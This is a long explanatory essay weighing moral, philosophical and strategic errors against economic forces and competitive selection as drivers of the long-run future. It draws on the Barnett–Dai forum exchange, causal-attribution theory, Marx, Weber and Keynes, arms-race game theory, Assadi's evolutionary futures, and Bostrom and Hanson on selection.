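# Whether Moral and Philosophical Errors or Economic Forces Will Shape the Long-Run Future More

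## The dispute and the terms it uses

The long-run future is the course of civilisation over centuries and far longer, including any settlement of space. People who study it disagree about what will shape it most. Some give the most weight to economic forces, such as prices, profits, consumer demand and competition. Others give the most weight to moral and philosophical errors. They think people, or the AI systems they rely on, may be wrong about what is good, whose interests count or how to reason about such questions, and that these mistakes could do more harm than anything else. The question predates AI. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on how far people control the world's direction, observes that today's world, with its nuclear weapons and changing climate, does not look much like what people in the 1870s presumably hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. Those people may have aimed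 at the wrong things, or their aims may have had little effect on the outcome.

### The exchange between Barnett and Dai

Two writers debated the question most directly in the comments on *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, which Matthew Barnett posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 December 2023. The forum is a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good.

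AI alignment means getting AI systems to try to do what their developers or users intend. Barnett argued in the post that if researchers succeed at this, people will use those systems mostly to raise their own consumption, because that is mostly what they do with wealth now. Aligned AIs would then be closer to obedient servants than to moral agents doing good. Barnett did not call alignment worthless, since unaligned AIs might have preferences that people would find even worse. But he rated its moral value as uncertain and potentially negative, because satisfying human wants could involve a great deal of suffering, possibly including the suffering of AIs.

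Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, first replied about the term "AI alignment". At least one early definition was much broader, and Dai had argued for keeping it, partly to remind AI companies that their obligations go beyond making AI do what people want. Dai conceded that this argument seemed lost. Dai also worried less about selfishness than about "moral/philosophical/strategic errors in general", found the way most people form their morality scary, and would push humanity to become more philosophically competent before pushing it to become less selfish.

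Barnett answered that the prediction did not depend on what people called alignment, and that the major AI companies already used the word to mean something close to doing what users want within moral norms. Barnett and Dai disagreed more sharply about errors. Barnett wrote that people often exaggerate how much moral reasoning determines history, and that "mundane economic forces" have had much more impact. In Barnett's view, much of what we consider morality is a by-product of how people get along and has little to do with deep reflection. Barnett then guessed at the source of the disagreement: "I probably expect the future of society to resemble the past more strongly" than Dai did.

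Dai's next comment asked what selfish consumption would look like a million years from now, when technology has matured. Dai suggested that selfish wants might be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone is vastly richer, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. Moral values, which can absorb resources without limit, would then account for most of what civilisation uses. Dai also doubted that economic forces favour selfish ends in particular. They select for agents who want resources and are good at getting them, but may leave those agents a good deal of freedom in how to use their gains once the rush for technology and space is over. Alternatively, civilisation might use up much of its reachable resources in wars, wasteful displays and races, and have little left to consume. Dai asked whether this was Barnett's main concern.

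Barnett thought it possible but unlikely that competition would destroy nearly everything, because it had not done so in the past and may even have raised total consumption by spurring innovation. Barnett argued that resources go to selfish ends because most economic agents are essentially selfish, and most consumers have little interest in changing their preferences through philosophy. People today are far richer than their ancestors, and so better able to satisfy their selfish wants, but they do not obviously give away a larger share of their income. Barnett called this a complicated debate and did not claim to have settled it. Barnett guessed that the remaining disagreement was over something like "how much will the future resemble the past?"

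Barnett and Dai both thought that a world with aligned AI could still go badly. Neither examined a particular episode in which moral argument and economic interest favoured different outcomes, so the historical claim at the centre of their exchange remained an assertion. It is also hard to judge how closely the future will resemble the past. Barnett extrapolated from how people have behaved as they grew richer, while Dai asked about conditions that no society has lived in, where the historical record helps only if the same mechanisms still operate.

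Barnett and Dai also used "economic forces" in somewhat different senses. Barnett mainly meant what consumers choose to buy, while Dai meant a contest that leaves resources with whoever is best at accumulating them. Much of the apparent disagreement in this area comes from words used loosely, so the terms are worth defining.

### The terms

*Economic forces* are the influence of prices, profits, wages, consumer demand and competition on what people and organisations do. They work largely through choice. A firm that makes what customers want earns more and makes more of it. *Selection* is the spread of practices, values or agents because they gain resources or reproduce faster, whether or not anyone wants them to spread. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives a mild example. People who care more about the distant future tend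 to save more, so their values could come to control a growing share of the world's wealth even if they persuade nobody.

An *evolutionary future*, a term from Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future might turn out well, and it need not involve anyone's mistake. For example, farming displaced hunting and gathering through thousands of years of territorial competition, and Assadi declines to call this an error because nobody was in a position to choose it.

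A *moral error* is a mistake about what is good or right, or about whose interests count. A *philosophical error* is a mistake on a question with no agreed method of settling it, such as one about ethics, consciousness or the theory of rational choice. Moral errors are therefore one kind of philosophical error, and mistakes about consciousness are another. Someone with good moral principles who cares about every conscious being may still do terrible harm if they wrongly conclude that a certain machine feels nothing.

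A *strategic error* is a choice, by one actor or several together, that defeats the choosers' own aims. The usual example is a ruinous arms race, which leaves every side poorer and less safe than it wanted to be. The line between strategic errors and selfishness is blurry. Dai saw wars and races as strategic errors but suspected that Barnett would attribute them to selfishness. Two people could therefore fully agree on how a disaster happened and still count it as support for opposite sides of the dispute.

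Meat-eating presents a similar difficulty. Factory farms did not exist in 1900 and now slaughter tens of billions of land animals. If a chicken's suffering matters, a shopper who thinks it doesn't is making a moral error. Another shopper thinks it matters but buys the chicken anyway, because giving up meat is a nuisance. That is closer to what Barnett believes about most people, and it involves no false belief. Both purchases look the same in the sales figures, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether error or self-interest produced it.

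People can speak of moral error without assuming that there are moral facts. Subjectivism is the view that right and wrong depend on people's attitudes, and Forethought discusses a form of it in which the standard is what an idealised version of a person would prefer. An error is then a gap between what people pursue and what they would endorse after reflecting in the way they think best. A drawback of this reading is that two people could each be free of error and still want incompatible futures.

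Several terms describe ways of avoiding or repairing mistakes. *Philosophical competence* is the ability to make real progress on philosophical questions and to know how unsure one should be about them. Knowing how unsure to be matters because a confident bad answer may do more damage than an admission of ignorance. *Collective moral learning* is a society's process of finding and correcting its moral errors, and it can succeed even where few individuals are good philosophers. *Moral convergence* means that people with different starting views come to hold the same moral view. This may happen because a good argument persuaded them or because dissenters were penalized, so convergence alone does not show that the shared view is right.

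*Social coordination* covers the norms, agreements and institutions by which people with different interests avoid conflict and act together. It can provide a *moral public good*, which is something many people want to exist for moral reasons and whose existence they can enjoy without having paid for it. For example, each person may be glad that a rainforest survives but leave others to pay for protecting it, so people may spend less separately than they would agree to spend together.

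*Digital minds* are AI systems or simulated brains that may have experiences or interests of their own. They matter to the dispute because they could be victims of moral error, and could also be workers, consumers and decision-makers. *Lock-in* is a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. The values may be good or bad, and the lock-in may be deliberate or accidental.

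There are three other main positions. Assadi holds that competition may determine the future against nearly everyone's wishes unless a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders restrains it. Others rely on institutions, such as open debate and elections, that let a society notice and correct its mistakes, whatever they turn out to be. Forethought places most of its hope in bargaining, in which groups with different moral views could trade so that each gets most of what it values.

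### Why the time-scale matters

Over a few decades, it may not matter much who is right. Most moral outlooks currently recommend similar things, because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. Forethought argues that this agreement will break down as technology lets people optimise for very specific goals. A future built to maximise pleasure and one built to satisfy preferences would both begin by curing diseases, but they could end up with almost nothing in common. A moral error that does little harm today might then mean losing most of the value the future could have had.

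A longer future also gives selection more time to work. Assadi points out that modern technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate every practice that is a disadvantage at a given level of technology. If technological change eventually slows or stops, competition can eliminate more of them, and the practices that win may stay dominant indefinitely.

Another possibility is lock-in, in which a civilisation keeps one set of values, whether good or mistaken, for as long as it lasts. A major reason values change is that people die and their successors disagree with them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Assadi defines as AI able to do almost all human labour more cheaply or effectively than humans can, might remove that source of change. AGI systems need not age, and people could copy them or, if their goals drifted, reset them to an earlier state. A civilisation that relied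 on such systems to make its decisions and enforce its laws might therefore lock in its values.

In his earlier book *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill estimated that the expected value of the future, given that humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it might be. The arguments about convergence and trade in the Forethought essay moved him close to 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5% to 10%. These figures are one philosopher's judgements, not measurements. Still, the size of the revision gives some idea of how much the future's expected value depends on how people will come to agree or bargain.

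### The practical choice

People who want to improve the long-run future would use their limited money, attention and political influence differently depending on which diagnosis they accept. In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, a running collection of forum comments, Dai favours a long international pause in AI development, probably of several decades, because some dangers would remain even if AI never seized power. For example, treating AI systems well may require understanding consciousness, and defending people against AI-powered manipulation may require understanding how philosophy makes progress. Dai doubts that humanity can solve all such problems without a pause.

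The main alternative is to hand much of the philosophical work to AI. In the same discussions, the philosopher Elliott Thornley expects aligned AIs to be assistants with no philosophical views of their own to act on. He thinks they could lay out every position on a question, with the objections and replies. Dai objects that the number of objections and replies grows exponentially, and that philosophers who have read the same literature still reach very different conclusions. MacAskill supports slowing AI development, including a pause at roughly human-level AI, but he would judge each measure by how much expected good it does, whereas Dai asks whether it reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

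If Barnett is right, both plans leave out a step. Better answers to moral questions would change little unless they also changed what people buy, vote for or permit, and Barnett argues that customers would not want AIs that work for humanity as a whole rather than for their owners. Effort would then do more good in laws, ownership and incentives. If Assadi's worry is right, coordination has to come first, because actors under heavy competitive pressure may be unable to act on good values even when they hold them.

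## What it means for one cause to shape history more than another

Barnett wrote that economic forces have had much more impact on history than moral reasoning, but did not say how to measure impact. "More" could mean at least five things, and good evidence for the claim in one sense may have no bearing on the others.

### Five senses of "more"

In the most familiar sense, one factor matters more than another if changing it would have changed the outcome more. Historians use this sense when they ask what would have happened without a certain invention or campaign. Which factor matters more then depends on how big a change to each they imagine, and economic and moral changes have no common unit, so nobody can say how many conversions to a cause are equivalent to a 10% fall in the price of sugar.

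How much a cause shapes history also depends on what would have taken its place. J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) discusses two men who commit a crime that their boss would otherwise have sent someone else to commit. On Mackie's account, their actions caused the crime even though it would have happened without them, and the criminal organisation may be a deeper cause. Many economic explanations have the same structure. If a mill owner lengthens the working day, but a rival would otherwise have done so and taken the business, the owner's morals made little difference to the hours people worked.

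Researchers who compare societies usually ask which factor explains more of the differences between them. A factor that is the same everywhere explains none of those differences, however powerful it is. If farmers in every country face the same pressure to cut costs, that pressure can't explain why some countries ban small cages for hens and others don't. Likewise, if all present societies are wrong about which minds can suffer, comparing them won't reveal the error, so researchers who rely on such comparisons could miss the errors that should worry Dai most.

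A cause can also set the direction of change without setting its speed. For example, beliefs about which decisions need a human may determine what firms automate, while falling computer prices may determine how quickly they do it.

One cause can also shape history more than another by having effects that last longer. A campaign that brings a reform twenty years early may do enormous good for those twenty years and make no difference afterwards, whereas a minor decision that tips a civilisation into lock-in might matter for as long as that civilisation exists. This sense is the most important one for the long-run future, but the historical record is too short for us to learn much about it.

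Finally, one cause may account for more of the value gained or lost. Suppose consumer demand determines almost everything about a future economy, including what it makes and who does the work, but the workers are digital minds who suffer, and people would stop using them if they knew about the suffering. Economic forces would explain nearly everything that happened, though most of what was bad about it would be due to a philosophical error. Barnett and Dai could both be right about such a world. Comparing causes this way requires a standard of value, so people who agree on every fact may still rank the causes differently.

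### Why causes that multiply have no unique shares

Even when everyone agrees on what "shaping history more" means, there may be no way to give each cause its own share. Suppose a reform happens only if some group has both the power and the motive to enact it. Without the power, there would be no reform, so power seems to account for 100% of it. Motive seems to account for 100% for the same reason, so the shares add up to 200%.

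The problem remains when the factors come in degrees. Suppose the amount of reform equals power multiplied by motive, and both start at 1. If power doubles and motive triples, reform rises from 1 to 6. How much of that increase we attribute to each factor depends on which change we count first.

| Order of counting | Gain credited to power | Gain credited to motive |
|---|---|---|
| Power first | 1 | 4 |
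| Motive first | 3 | 2 |
| Average of both orders | 2 | 3 |

Motive looks four times as important as power in one row and less important in the next. Game theorists often use the average, which they call the Shapley value. Another option is to take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition and gives power 39% and motive 61%. But these are shares of the growth in the logarithm, and the method fails if either factor starts at zero. Statisticians are still proposing solutions. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for two factors that are each either present or absent, applied after the outcome has occurred. Any such method requires a choice about how to treat the joint effect, and historians who choose differently will report different shares for the same event.

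The geneticist Richard Lewontin gives a simpler illustration in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), a paper first published in 1974. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man lays the bricks and the other only prepares the mortar, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the quantities of bricks and mortar. Lewontin concludes that nobody can assign quantities to the interacting causes of a single event.

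Geneticists had tried to get round this by studying differences. They can't divide one person's height between genes and environment, so they ask how much of the spread of heights goes with differences in each. They write

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

where Y is one individual's height and μ is the population average. G is the average height of everyone with the same genes, and E is the average for everyone in the same environment. GE is the joint effect of genes and environment beyond the sum of their separate effects, and e is whatever is left over. Analysis of variance compares how much each term varies across the population.

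Lewontin objected that the result describes one population at one time and does not show how the causes work. Suppose that, among 100 countries, reform happens only where reformers have both power and motive. They have power in 90 countries and motive in 50, with no link between the two, so 45 countries reform. In an analysis of variance, motive then accounts for 82% of the variation, power for 9% and their interaction for 9%. If reformers instead have motive in 90 countries and power in 50, power accounts for 82%, even though reform still requires both in the same way.

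Removing one source of variation also does not always reduce the total. Suppose that, out of 100 countries, reformers have power in 50 and motive in 50, but both in only 25. Then 25 countries reform and 75 do not. If reformers had power everywhere, 50 would reform and 50 would not, so outcomes would vary more. Lewontin shows that variation can likewise increase when a geneticist holds either genes or environment fixed.

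The method shows how causes work when their effects add up, but Lewontin regarded this as a very special case. In one experiment he cites, temperature affected the survival of larvae differently in most genetic types of fruit fly, and a type that did better than another at one temperature could do worse at a different one. He also points out that some traits vary little in the conditions a species has usually lived in and much more in new ones. The influence of moral beliefs might be like that. Even a careful study showing that they explained little of the difference between past societies would not show whether they will matter more, or even less, in a civilisation with digital minds and far greater wealth.

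Some comparisons between causes still make sense. In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott (2006) notes that it is widely agreed to be meaningless to divide credit among causes in a single case, but holds that one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation across a population. In another paper, Northcott argues that analysis of variance is the wrong way to measure this responsibility and suggests an alternative. A historian could therefore reasonably claim that wealth explains more than religion about which countries adopted some policy, as long as the historian specifies the countries and the period.

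A single event has causes even if none of them has a share of it. Mackie considers a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire, including inflammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not sufficient without the other conditions, and it was not necessary, because a different set, such as one with an overturned stove, could also have caused a fire. Mackie calls this an inus condition. Power and motive are also indispensable parts of a sufficient set, but each is necessary as well, because the imagined reform could not happen any other way.

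People usually pick out one such condition as "the" cause because they have a particular comparison in mind. Mackie calls the range of cases they are comparing the causal field. If someone asks why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, the answer may be radiation. If they ask why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, the answer must be something else, perhaps his constitution. Two historians can likewise name different causes for British abolition without contradicting each other, if one compares Britain with its own past and the other with its rivals.

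### Marx, Weber and Keynes

The best-known claims about ideas and interests are older than this literature, and they answer different questions. Karl Marx gave economic life priority in *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). He argued that people enter into relations of production, such as those between employer and worker, that suit the technology and skills of their time. These relations form the economic structure of society. Law and politics rest on it, and "definite forms of social consciousness" correspond to it. When property relations start to hold production back, a period of social revolution begins.

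Marx thought that ideas played a part in historical change. He wrote that people become conscious of the underlying conflict in legal, religious or philosophical terms and fight it out in those terms. But he held that a problem arises only when the material conditions for solving it exist or are forming. If that is right, we should expect moral campaigns against a profitable practice to succeed only once the economy can do without it. This is mostly a claim about the direction and timing of change, not about the percentage of it that each cause explains.

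Marx held that technology explains a society's economic structure, but also that capitalism constantly improves technology, so it is unclear which explains which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher G. A. Cohen answered with a functional explanation, which explains something by its effects. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Cohen argued that a society similarly has capitalism because capitalism develops its productive power, and will replace capitalism when it stops doing so.

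The philosopher G. A. Cohen explained economic arrangements by their useful effects on production. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that this gives history purposes that belong to nobody. Biology avoids the problem because natural selection explains how useful traits spread. Cohen replied that even before Darwin supplied that mechanism, someone with enough evidence that animals fit their surroundings could have been justified in saying that birds have hollow bones because they help them fly. The comparable evidence for societies is patchy, since some stagnated for long periods without replacing the arrangements that held them back.

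Marxists could borrow the biological mechanism and say that people try out new economic arrangements and the productive ones survive. The future would then depend on chance variations, and Marxists would have to give up Marx's confident prediction of communism. This version also allows ideas a larger role than Marx's slogans suggest. A moral or religious idea might inspire a new arrangement, and selection might then determine whether it spreads. Both steps would be necessary, which raises the problem of power and motive again.

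The German sociologist Max Weber thought that interests directly drive what people do, but that ideas have often acted like railway switchmen, who decide which track a train takes without supplying its force. He included religious interests as well as economic ones. A Buddhist monk and a Puritan merchant both badly wanted salvation, but the monk sought release from the cycle of rebirth and withdrew from working life, while the merchant sought proof of God's favour and worked methodically at a trade. Weber added that warriors, peasants and merchants tended towards different kinds of religion, so economic position had some influence on ideas too. His image fits Dai's view fairly well, because a mistaken idea can do great harm by redirecting people's interests, without having to overpower them.

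The economist John Maynard Keynes went further in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He wrote that "the power of vested interests is vastly exaggerated" compared with the slow spread of ideas, whether the ideas are right or wrong. He thought that few people take up new economic or political theories after the age of 25 or 30, so officials act on theories they learned when young. This delay makes his claim hard to test. A study of one decade might find that people with vested interests prevailed in every dispute, even if ideas from a generation earlier had determined what those people took their interests to be. Keynes offered no systematic evidence, and he did not explain why some dead economists' theories survive and others don't, which may depend on whether the theories suit powerful people.

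### Whether an arms race is an error

Wasteful competition, such as an arms race, is the hardest case to classify. Dai calls it a strategic error, but others could just as naturally attribute it to competitive forces.

In a simple arms race, two states each decide whether to arm. If neither arms, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both arm, each gets 1. A state that arms alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Whatever the other does, each state does better by arming, so both arm and get 1 when they could have had 3. Together they have defeated their own aims, which is a strategic error in Dai's sense. But neither state believes anything false, and neither could have done better by reasoning more carefully on its own. They needed an agreement that each could trust the other to keep.

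If the payoff for arming alone falls from 4 to 2, each state would prefer not to arm when it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back. A race can still start if each wrongly suspects that the other intends to arm, or if their leaders believe that arming alone is worth 4. In these cases true beliefs could have prevented the race, so it is natural to call the cause an error. An observer who saw only the growing arsenals could not tell which of these situations the states were in.

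Keynes describes a case that is hard to attribute to either economic forces or mistaken ideas. He thought the struggle for export markets was an economic cause of war, and probably a predominant one in the nineteenth century. Under the gold standard and the economic orthodoxy of the time, he argued, governments had no other way to relieve distress at home, so statesmen who fought for markets understood their position correctly. He expected that countries would have much less reason to fight over trade if they learned to maintain full employment through domestic policy. If he was right, the competition for markets was a real economic pressure that a mistaken theory had helped create.

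How we classify cases such as wasteful competition can reverse the verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring interactions between causes, that the future loses 100 units of value: 20 to false moral beliefs, 30 to selfish consumption and 50 to wasteful competition. Errors cause 70 of the 100 units if we count competition as an error, but only 20 if we count it as an economic force.

Counting wasteful competition separately is clearer. We can then ask of each case, including the race among AI developers, whether better beliefs would have stopped it or only a binding agreement could. This does little to settle Barnett's disagreement with Dai, because Barnett thinks competition is unlikely to consume most of what civilisation has, and so considers the disputed category small however we classify it. They would still disagree about whether richer people will keep spending mainly on themselves,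 and whether those people would act differently if they reasoned better about morality.

The classification matters more when comparing Dai with Assadi, since both take destructive competition seriously. Assadi's remedies, such as coordination between states, do not require anyone to get better at philosophy. Dai could reply that wiser states would have built the necessary institutions before the race began. Relabelling arms races does not settle whether better reasoning makes rivals more likely to reach and keep agreements, which is an empirical question.

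## Competition that nobody steers

Rivals who cannot trust each other may arm even when none of them is confused. Assadi asks whether competition could shape the whole long-run future in the same way. People might reason well and want good things, yet anyone who gave up an advantage to get them would fall behind someone who did not.

### What counts as an evolutionary future

Assadi counts a future as evolutionary if it differs significantly and persistently from what the dominant actors would have picked had they been able to choose the world's course before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied does not qualify, because any result the actors might have accepted in bargaining counts as chosen. Competition set up on purpose, such as a market that a government maintains to get cheap goods, does not qualify either. Assadi also excludes near-term extinction,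 although failures to cooperate could cause that too.

The definition is hard to apply when the dominant actors would have rejected a direction that many other people wanted. Suppose competition between states helped bring about mass democracy. The nobles who dominated Europe in 1700 would presumably not have chosen it, but many of their subjects might have.

Besides entrenching one set of practices, competition might change what the actors want. Suppose firms keep copying the digital minds that work hardest, and those are the ones most afraid of underperforming. Such minds might eventually make most of the world's decisions. If they later gained the power to stop competing, they would choose a future based on values that competition had selected for.

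### Three conditions that could prevent one

Assadi thinks that a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each, in principle, prevent this.

A world government could forbid practices that bring an economic or military advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though the largest units of human organisation have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers, which may suggest that a single state comes next. National elites might gradually merge into a world government, or one country might outgrow the rest and conquer them. Industrialisation raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. Even a world state that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth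 stops supporting life.

*The Time of Perils* (2025), a working paper, argues more confidently from several theories of international relations that humanity will probably unite under a "world system of governance" if it avoids extinction. That term covers institutions and norms as well as governments, so such a system might lack the power to ban a profitable practice. A world government with that power could become a tyranny, and with no rivals it could stagnate without being overtaken.

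Strong multilateral coordination would restrain competition without requiring a common ruler. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and assigned them to boats by lot. Each boat then moved to the next spot each day, and the fishers policed the scheme themselves. States have likewise worked together to cut their use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

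Coordinating on everything that confers an advantage would be much harder. States often can't prove how strong they are without giving away secrets, and nothing binds them to their promises. Assadi considers some technical remedies, such as making each party to a treaty deposit money that it forfeits if it cheats, or having rivals jointly build robots to enforce the agreement. But jointly built machines would be hard to trust. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write arms-inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but would accept fake warheads as real, and the winner succeeded.

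A group with a strong defensive advantage could ignore its competitors and still survive. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. Space might eventually offer similar protection, because the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other in tens of billions of years. Assadi is unsure whether technology will favour defenders, and whether people would give up present consumption for such a distant benefit.

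### The lower bound

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi offers no estimates. For illustration, suppose the three probabilities are 70%, 60% and 50%. Multiplying them gives 21%. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first, the figure falls to about 17%.

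Assadi concludes that only someone with a specific set of very confident beliefs can dismiss the possibility, but somewhat less confident beliefs also give a low bound. Someone who thinks each of the three safeguards is 80% likely to exist, even if the others fail, gets a lower bound of 0.8%. But 80% is hard to justify at every step, because the same causes could defeat several safeguards. States that distrust each other too much to form a world government may also distrust each other too much to agree to strong treaties. If the first safeguard has a 20% chance of being absent, and each of the others has a 60% chance of being absent when the earlier ones are, the bound rises to about 7%.

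Even without these safeguards, an evolutionary future may not be inevitable. If it would follow only half the time, the 21% becomes 10.5%. But a world government might exist and fail to restrain competition, so the true probability could be higher than the bound.

### How fast selection works

The speed of selection depends on how much faster one group grows than another. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models this with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

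dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is its growth rate and f̄ is the average growth rate of the whole population. When there are only two groups, the ratio between them changes exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference in their growth rates. The time they take to reach equal size is therefore

T = ln(larger group ÷ smaller group) ÷ (difference in growth rates)

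Suppose two traditions start at a size ratio of 99 to 1 and the smaller grows one percentage point a year faster. They reach parity after about 460 years, which is the natural logarithm of 99 (about 4.6) divided by 0.01. Other starting ratios and differences in growth rate give the following times to parity.

| Smaller tradition's starting share | 0.1 points faster | 1 point faster | 5 points faster |
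|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,600 years | 460 years | 92 years |
| One in a million | 13,800 years | 1,380 years | 276 years |

A tradition that starts ten thousand times smaller takes only about three times as long. The change is also easy to overlook at first. In the 460-year case, the smaller tradition has only 7% of the population after 200 years, but reaches 99% about 460 years after parity.

These figures assume that the advantage lasts. A tradition that began this process in 1566 would reach parity about now, but only if it had kept growing faster through industrialisation, mass schooling and contraception. The figures also assume that children stay in the tradition. Losing 1% of its members to the larger tradition each year would cancel out a one-percentage-point growth advantage.

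*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and averages nine children per woman. If such a group began at 1% of the population, women outside it had two children each, and nobody moved between groups, it would make up half the population in about three generations. So over a few centuries, people's freedom to leave a tradition or copy another may matter as much as birth rates.

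### What the rise of farming shows

The spread of farming is Assadi's main historical example. The physiologist and writer Jared Diamond called it "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". The economist Samuel Bowles wrote in New Scientist (2011) that in many regions the first farmers were smaller and sicker than foragers. He pointed out that their poor health could have come from living close to each other and to their animals, so skeletons alone can't show whether farming was a worse way to get food.

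Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, compared how much food energy farming and foraging returned per hour of work. He used data on recent foragers and on farmers with hand tools, and accounted for the time spent husking and grinding grain and for the grain lost in storage or kept for seed. Farming returned about 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foraging about 1,662, so farmers got 63% as much. After he allowed for the risk of crop failure and the wait between sowing and eating, the figure was 58%.

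These estimates are rough because the foraging data come from few groups, whose returns varied widely. But most of the likely biases make farming look more productive than it was. Modern foragers live on poorer land than their ancestors did, and modern crops are better than the first ones. For example, people can eat 76% of a harvest of domesticated einkorn wheat but only 46% of a wild one. Recent farmers may have less land than early farmers had, which would bias the comparison the other way, so Bowles raised the farming returns by about 8%.

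A little farming might have been worthwhile even if foraging was better on average, because a forager who planted a small plot could give up the least rewarding hours of foraging. This doesn't explain why people came to depend on farming, which meant giving up the most rewarding foraging too. Bowles suggests that unusual local conditions made full-time farming worthwhile in a few places, and that the groups who farmed there then outgrew or displaced their neighbours. Settled mothers could raise children more easily. Farmers also had grain and livestock that others might steal, which gave them a reason to arm, and their denser populations helped them take land.

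If Bowles is right, farming is good evidence for selection and rather poor evidence for economic forces in Barnett's sense, because people choosing the easiest way to eat would mostly have continued foraging. The two explanations are compatible where farming did produce more food for the same work, and later research has not found low productivity essential to farming's emergence. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* describes a paper that found higher productivity helped farming emerge but was not required.

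Ideas about ownership may have been necessary too. WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013) reports Bowles's later theory that people farmed partly because they liked property. A family has little reason to tend a field for months if others feel entitled to the crop. If the theory is right, selection spread a way of life that depended on a social norm, and the norm may have spread because the farmers who held it multiplied.

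Early foragers could not coordinate across continents, so farming is a weaker guide to a future in which people can. Whether people would have chosen farming also depends on how far ahead they could see. A forager who saw only the next few thousand years might have rejected it, but might have accepted it after also seeing modern medicine.

### Bostrom and Hanson on where selection could lead

Bostrom describes possible futures, without predicting them, to undermine the assumption that evolution will continue to produce things we value. In one, people can copy their minds into computers, becoming "uploads". Some uploads outsource their arithmetic to specialised software modules, then their talking and eventually their deciding. They outcompete uploads who don't, until the economy consists of very capable modules and nobody is conscious to enjoy what it produces. In another future, workers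 are still conscious but have given up friendship, humour and play for non-stop drudgery.

Play and art may have survived so far partly because they advertise health, skill or wealth. Bostrom doubts that they will survive for this reason in future, since there may be more efficient ways to prove such things. For example, lenders already judge wealth by bank statements rather than expensive watches.

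Bostrom calls agents who keep consciousness and interests of this kind "eudaemonic agents". Competitors might wipe them out, or grow faster and leave them with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. The growth calculation above describes only shares, so a tradition that falls from 99% to 1% may have as many members as ever. Bostrom would still count such a decline as a disaster, because the faster-growing agents would take resources that could have supported many more worthwhile lives.

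Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not protect eudaemonic agents. Stronger competitors might steal from them or influence governments against them. Their own values, or their descendants', might change. And even if millions of people wanted such agents to exist in the distant future, each might leave the others to pay, as happens with moral public goods generally. Bostrom suggests taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising eudaemonic minds. He argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in this way, though it need not be a world government. He allows that, without a singleton, some eudaemonic agents might still survive a war by joining the winning side in an alliance that its members could not leave.

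Assadi and Bostrom both draw on the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's work on space colonisation, settlers who spend resources on anything except further expansion gradually lose out to those who don't. Hanson has also called the present a "dream time", a brief period in which people are rich enough to ignore competitive pressure. Bostrom gives a reason to expect this period to end. An unrestrained population grows exponentially, but even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed.

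Hanson used to think that only a world government could direct global change, and that it would suffer from decay and poor accountability. In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, he observes that policies already converge strongly without one, because the elites who make them share a world monoculture.

In his later essays on cultural drift, Hanson treats that monoculture as a danger. When the world had many separate cultures, he argues, those with harmful norms tended to shrink or to copy more successful neighbours. Norms still change, but with so few separate cultures there is much less selection to remove the bad changes. His main example is low fertility, which could shrink the dominant culture until insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, replace it.

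Hanson's later argument makes Assadi's remedies look riskier. Global coordination could stop competition from forcing everyone into a bad practice, but it could also spread one bad norm everywhere and leave no society without it for comparison. Drift need not involve a moral error, since people might have small families for reasons they would endorse after reflection and still leave few successors who share their values.

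### Whether people can compete and keep their values

Wealth allows societies to keep some practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. But income per person rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. If output grows by 3% a year and population by 1%, income per person doubles in about 35 years. If population growth rose to 5%, income per person would halve in about 36. Human biology makes such growth unlikely, but a population of uploads could double in days. A society could limit copying, but if copying brought an advantage, its rivals would need to accept limits too.

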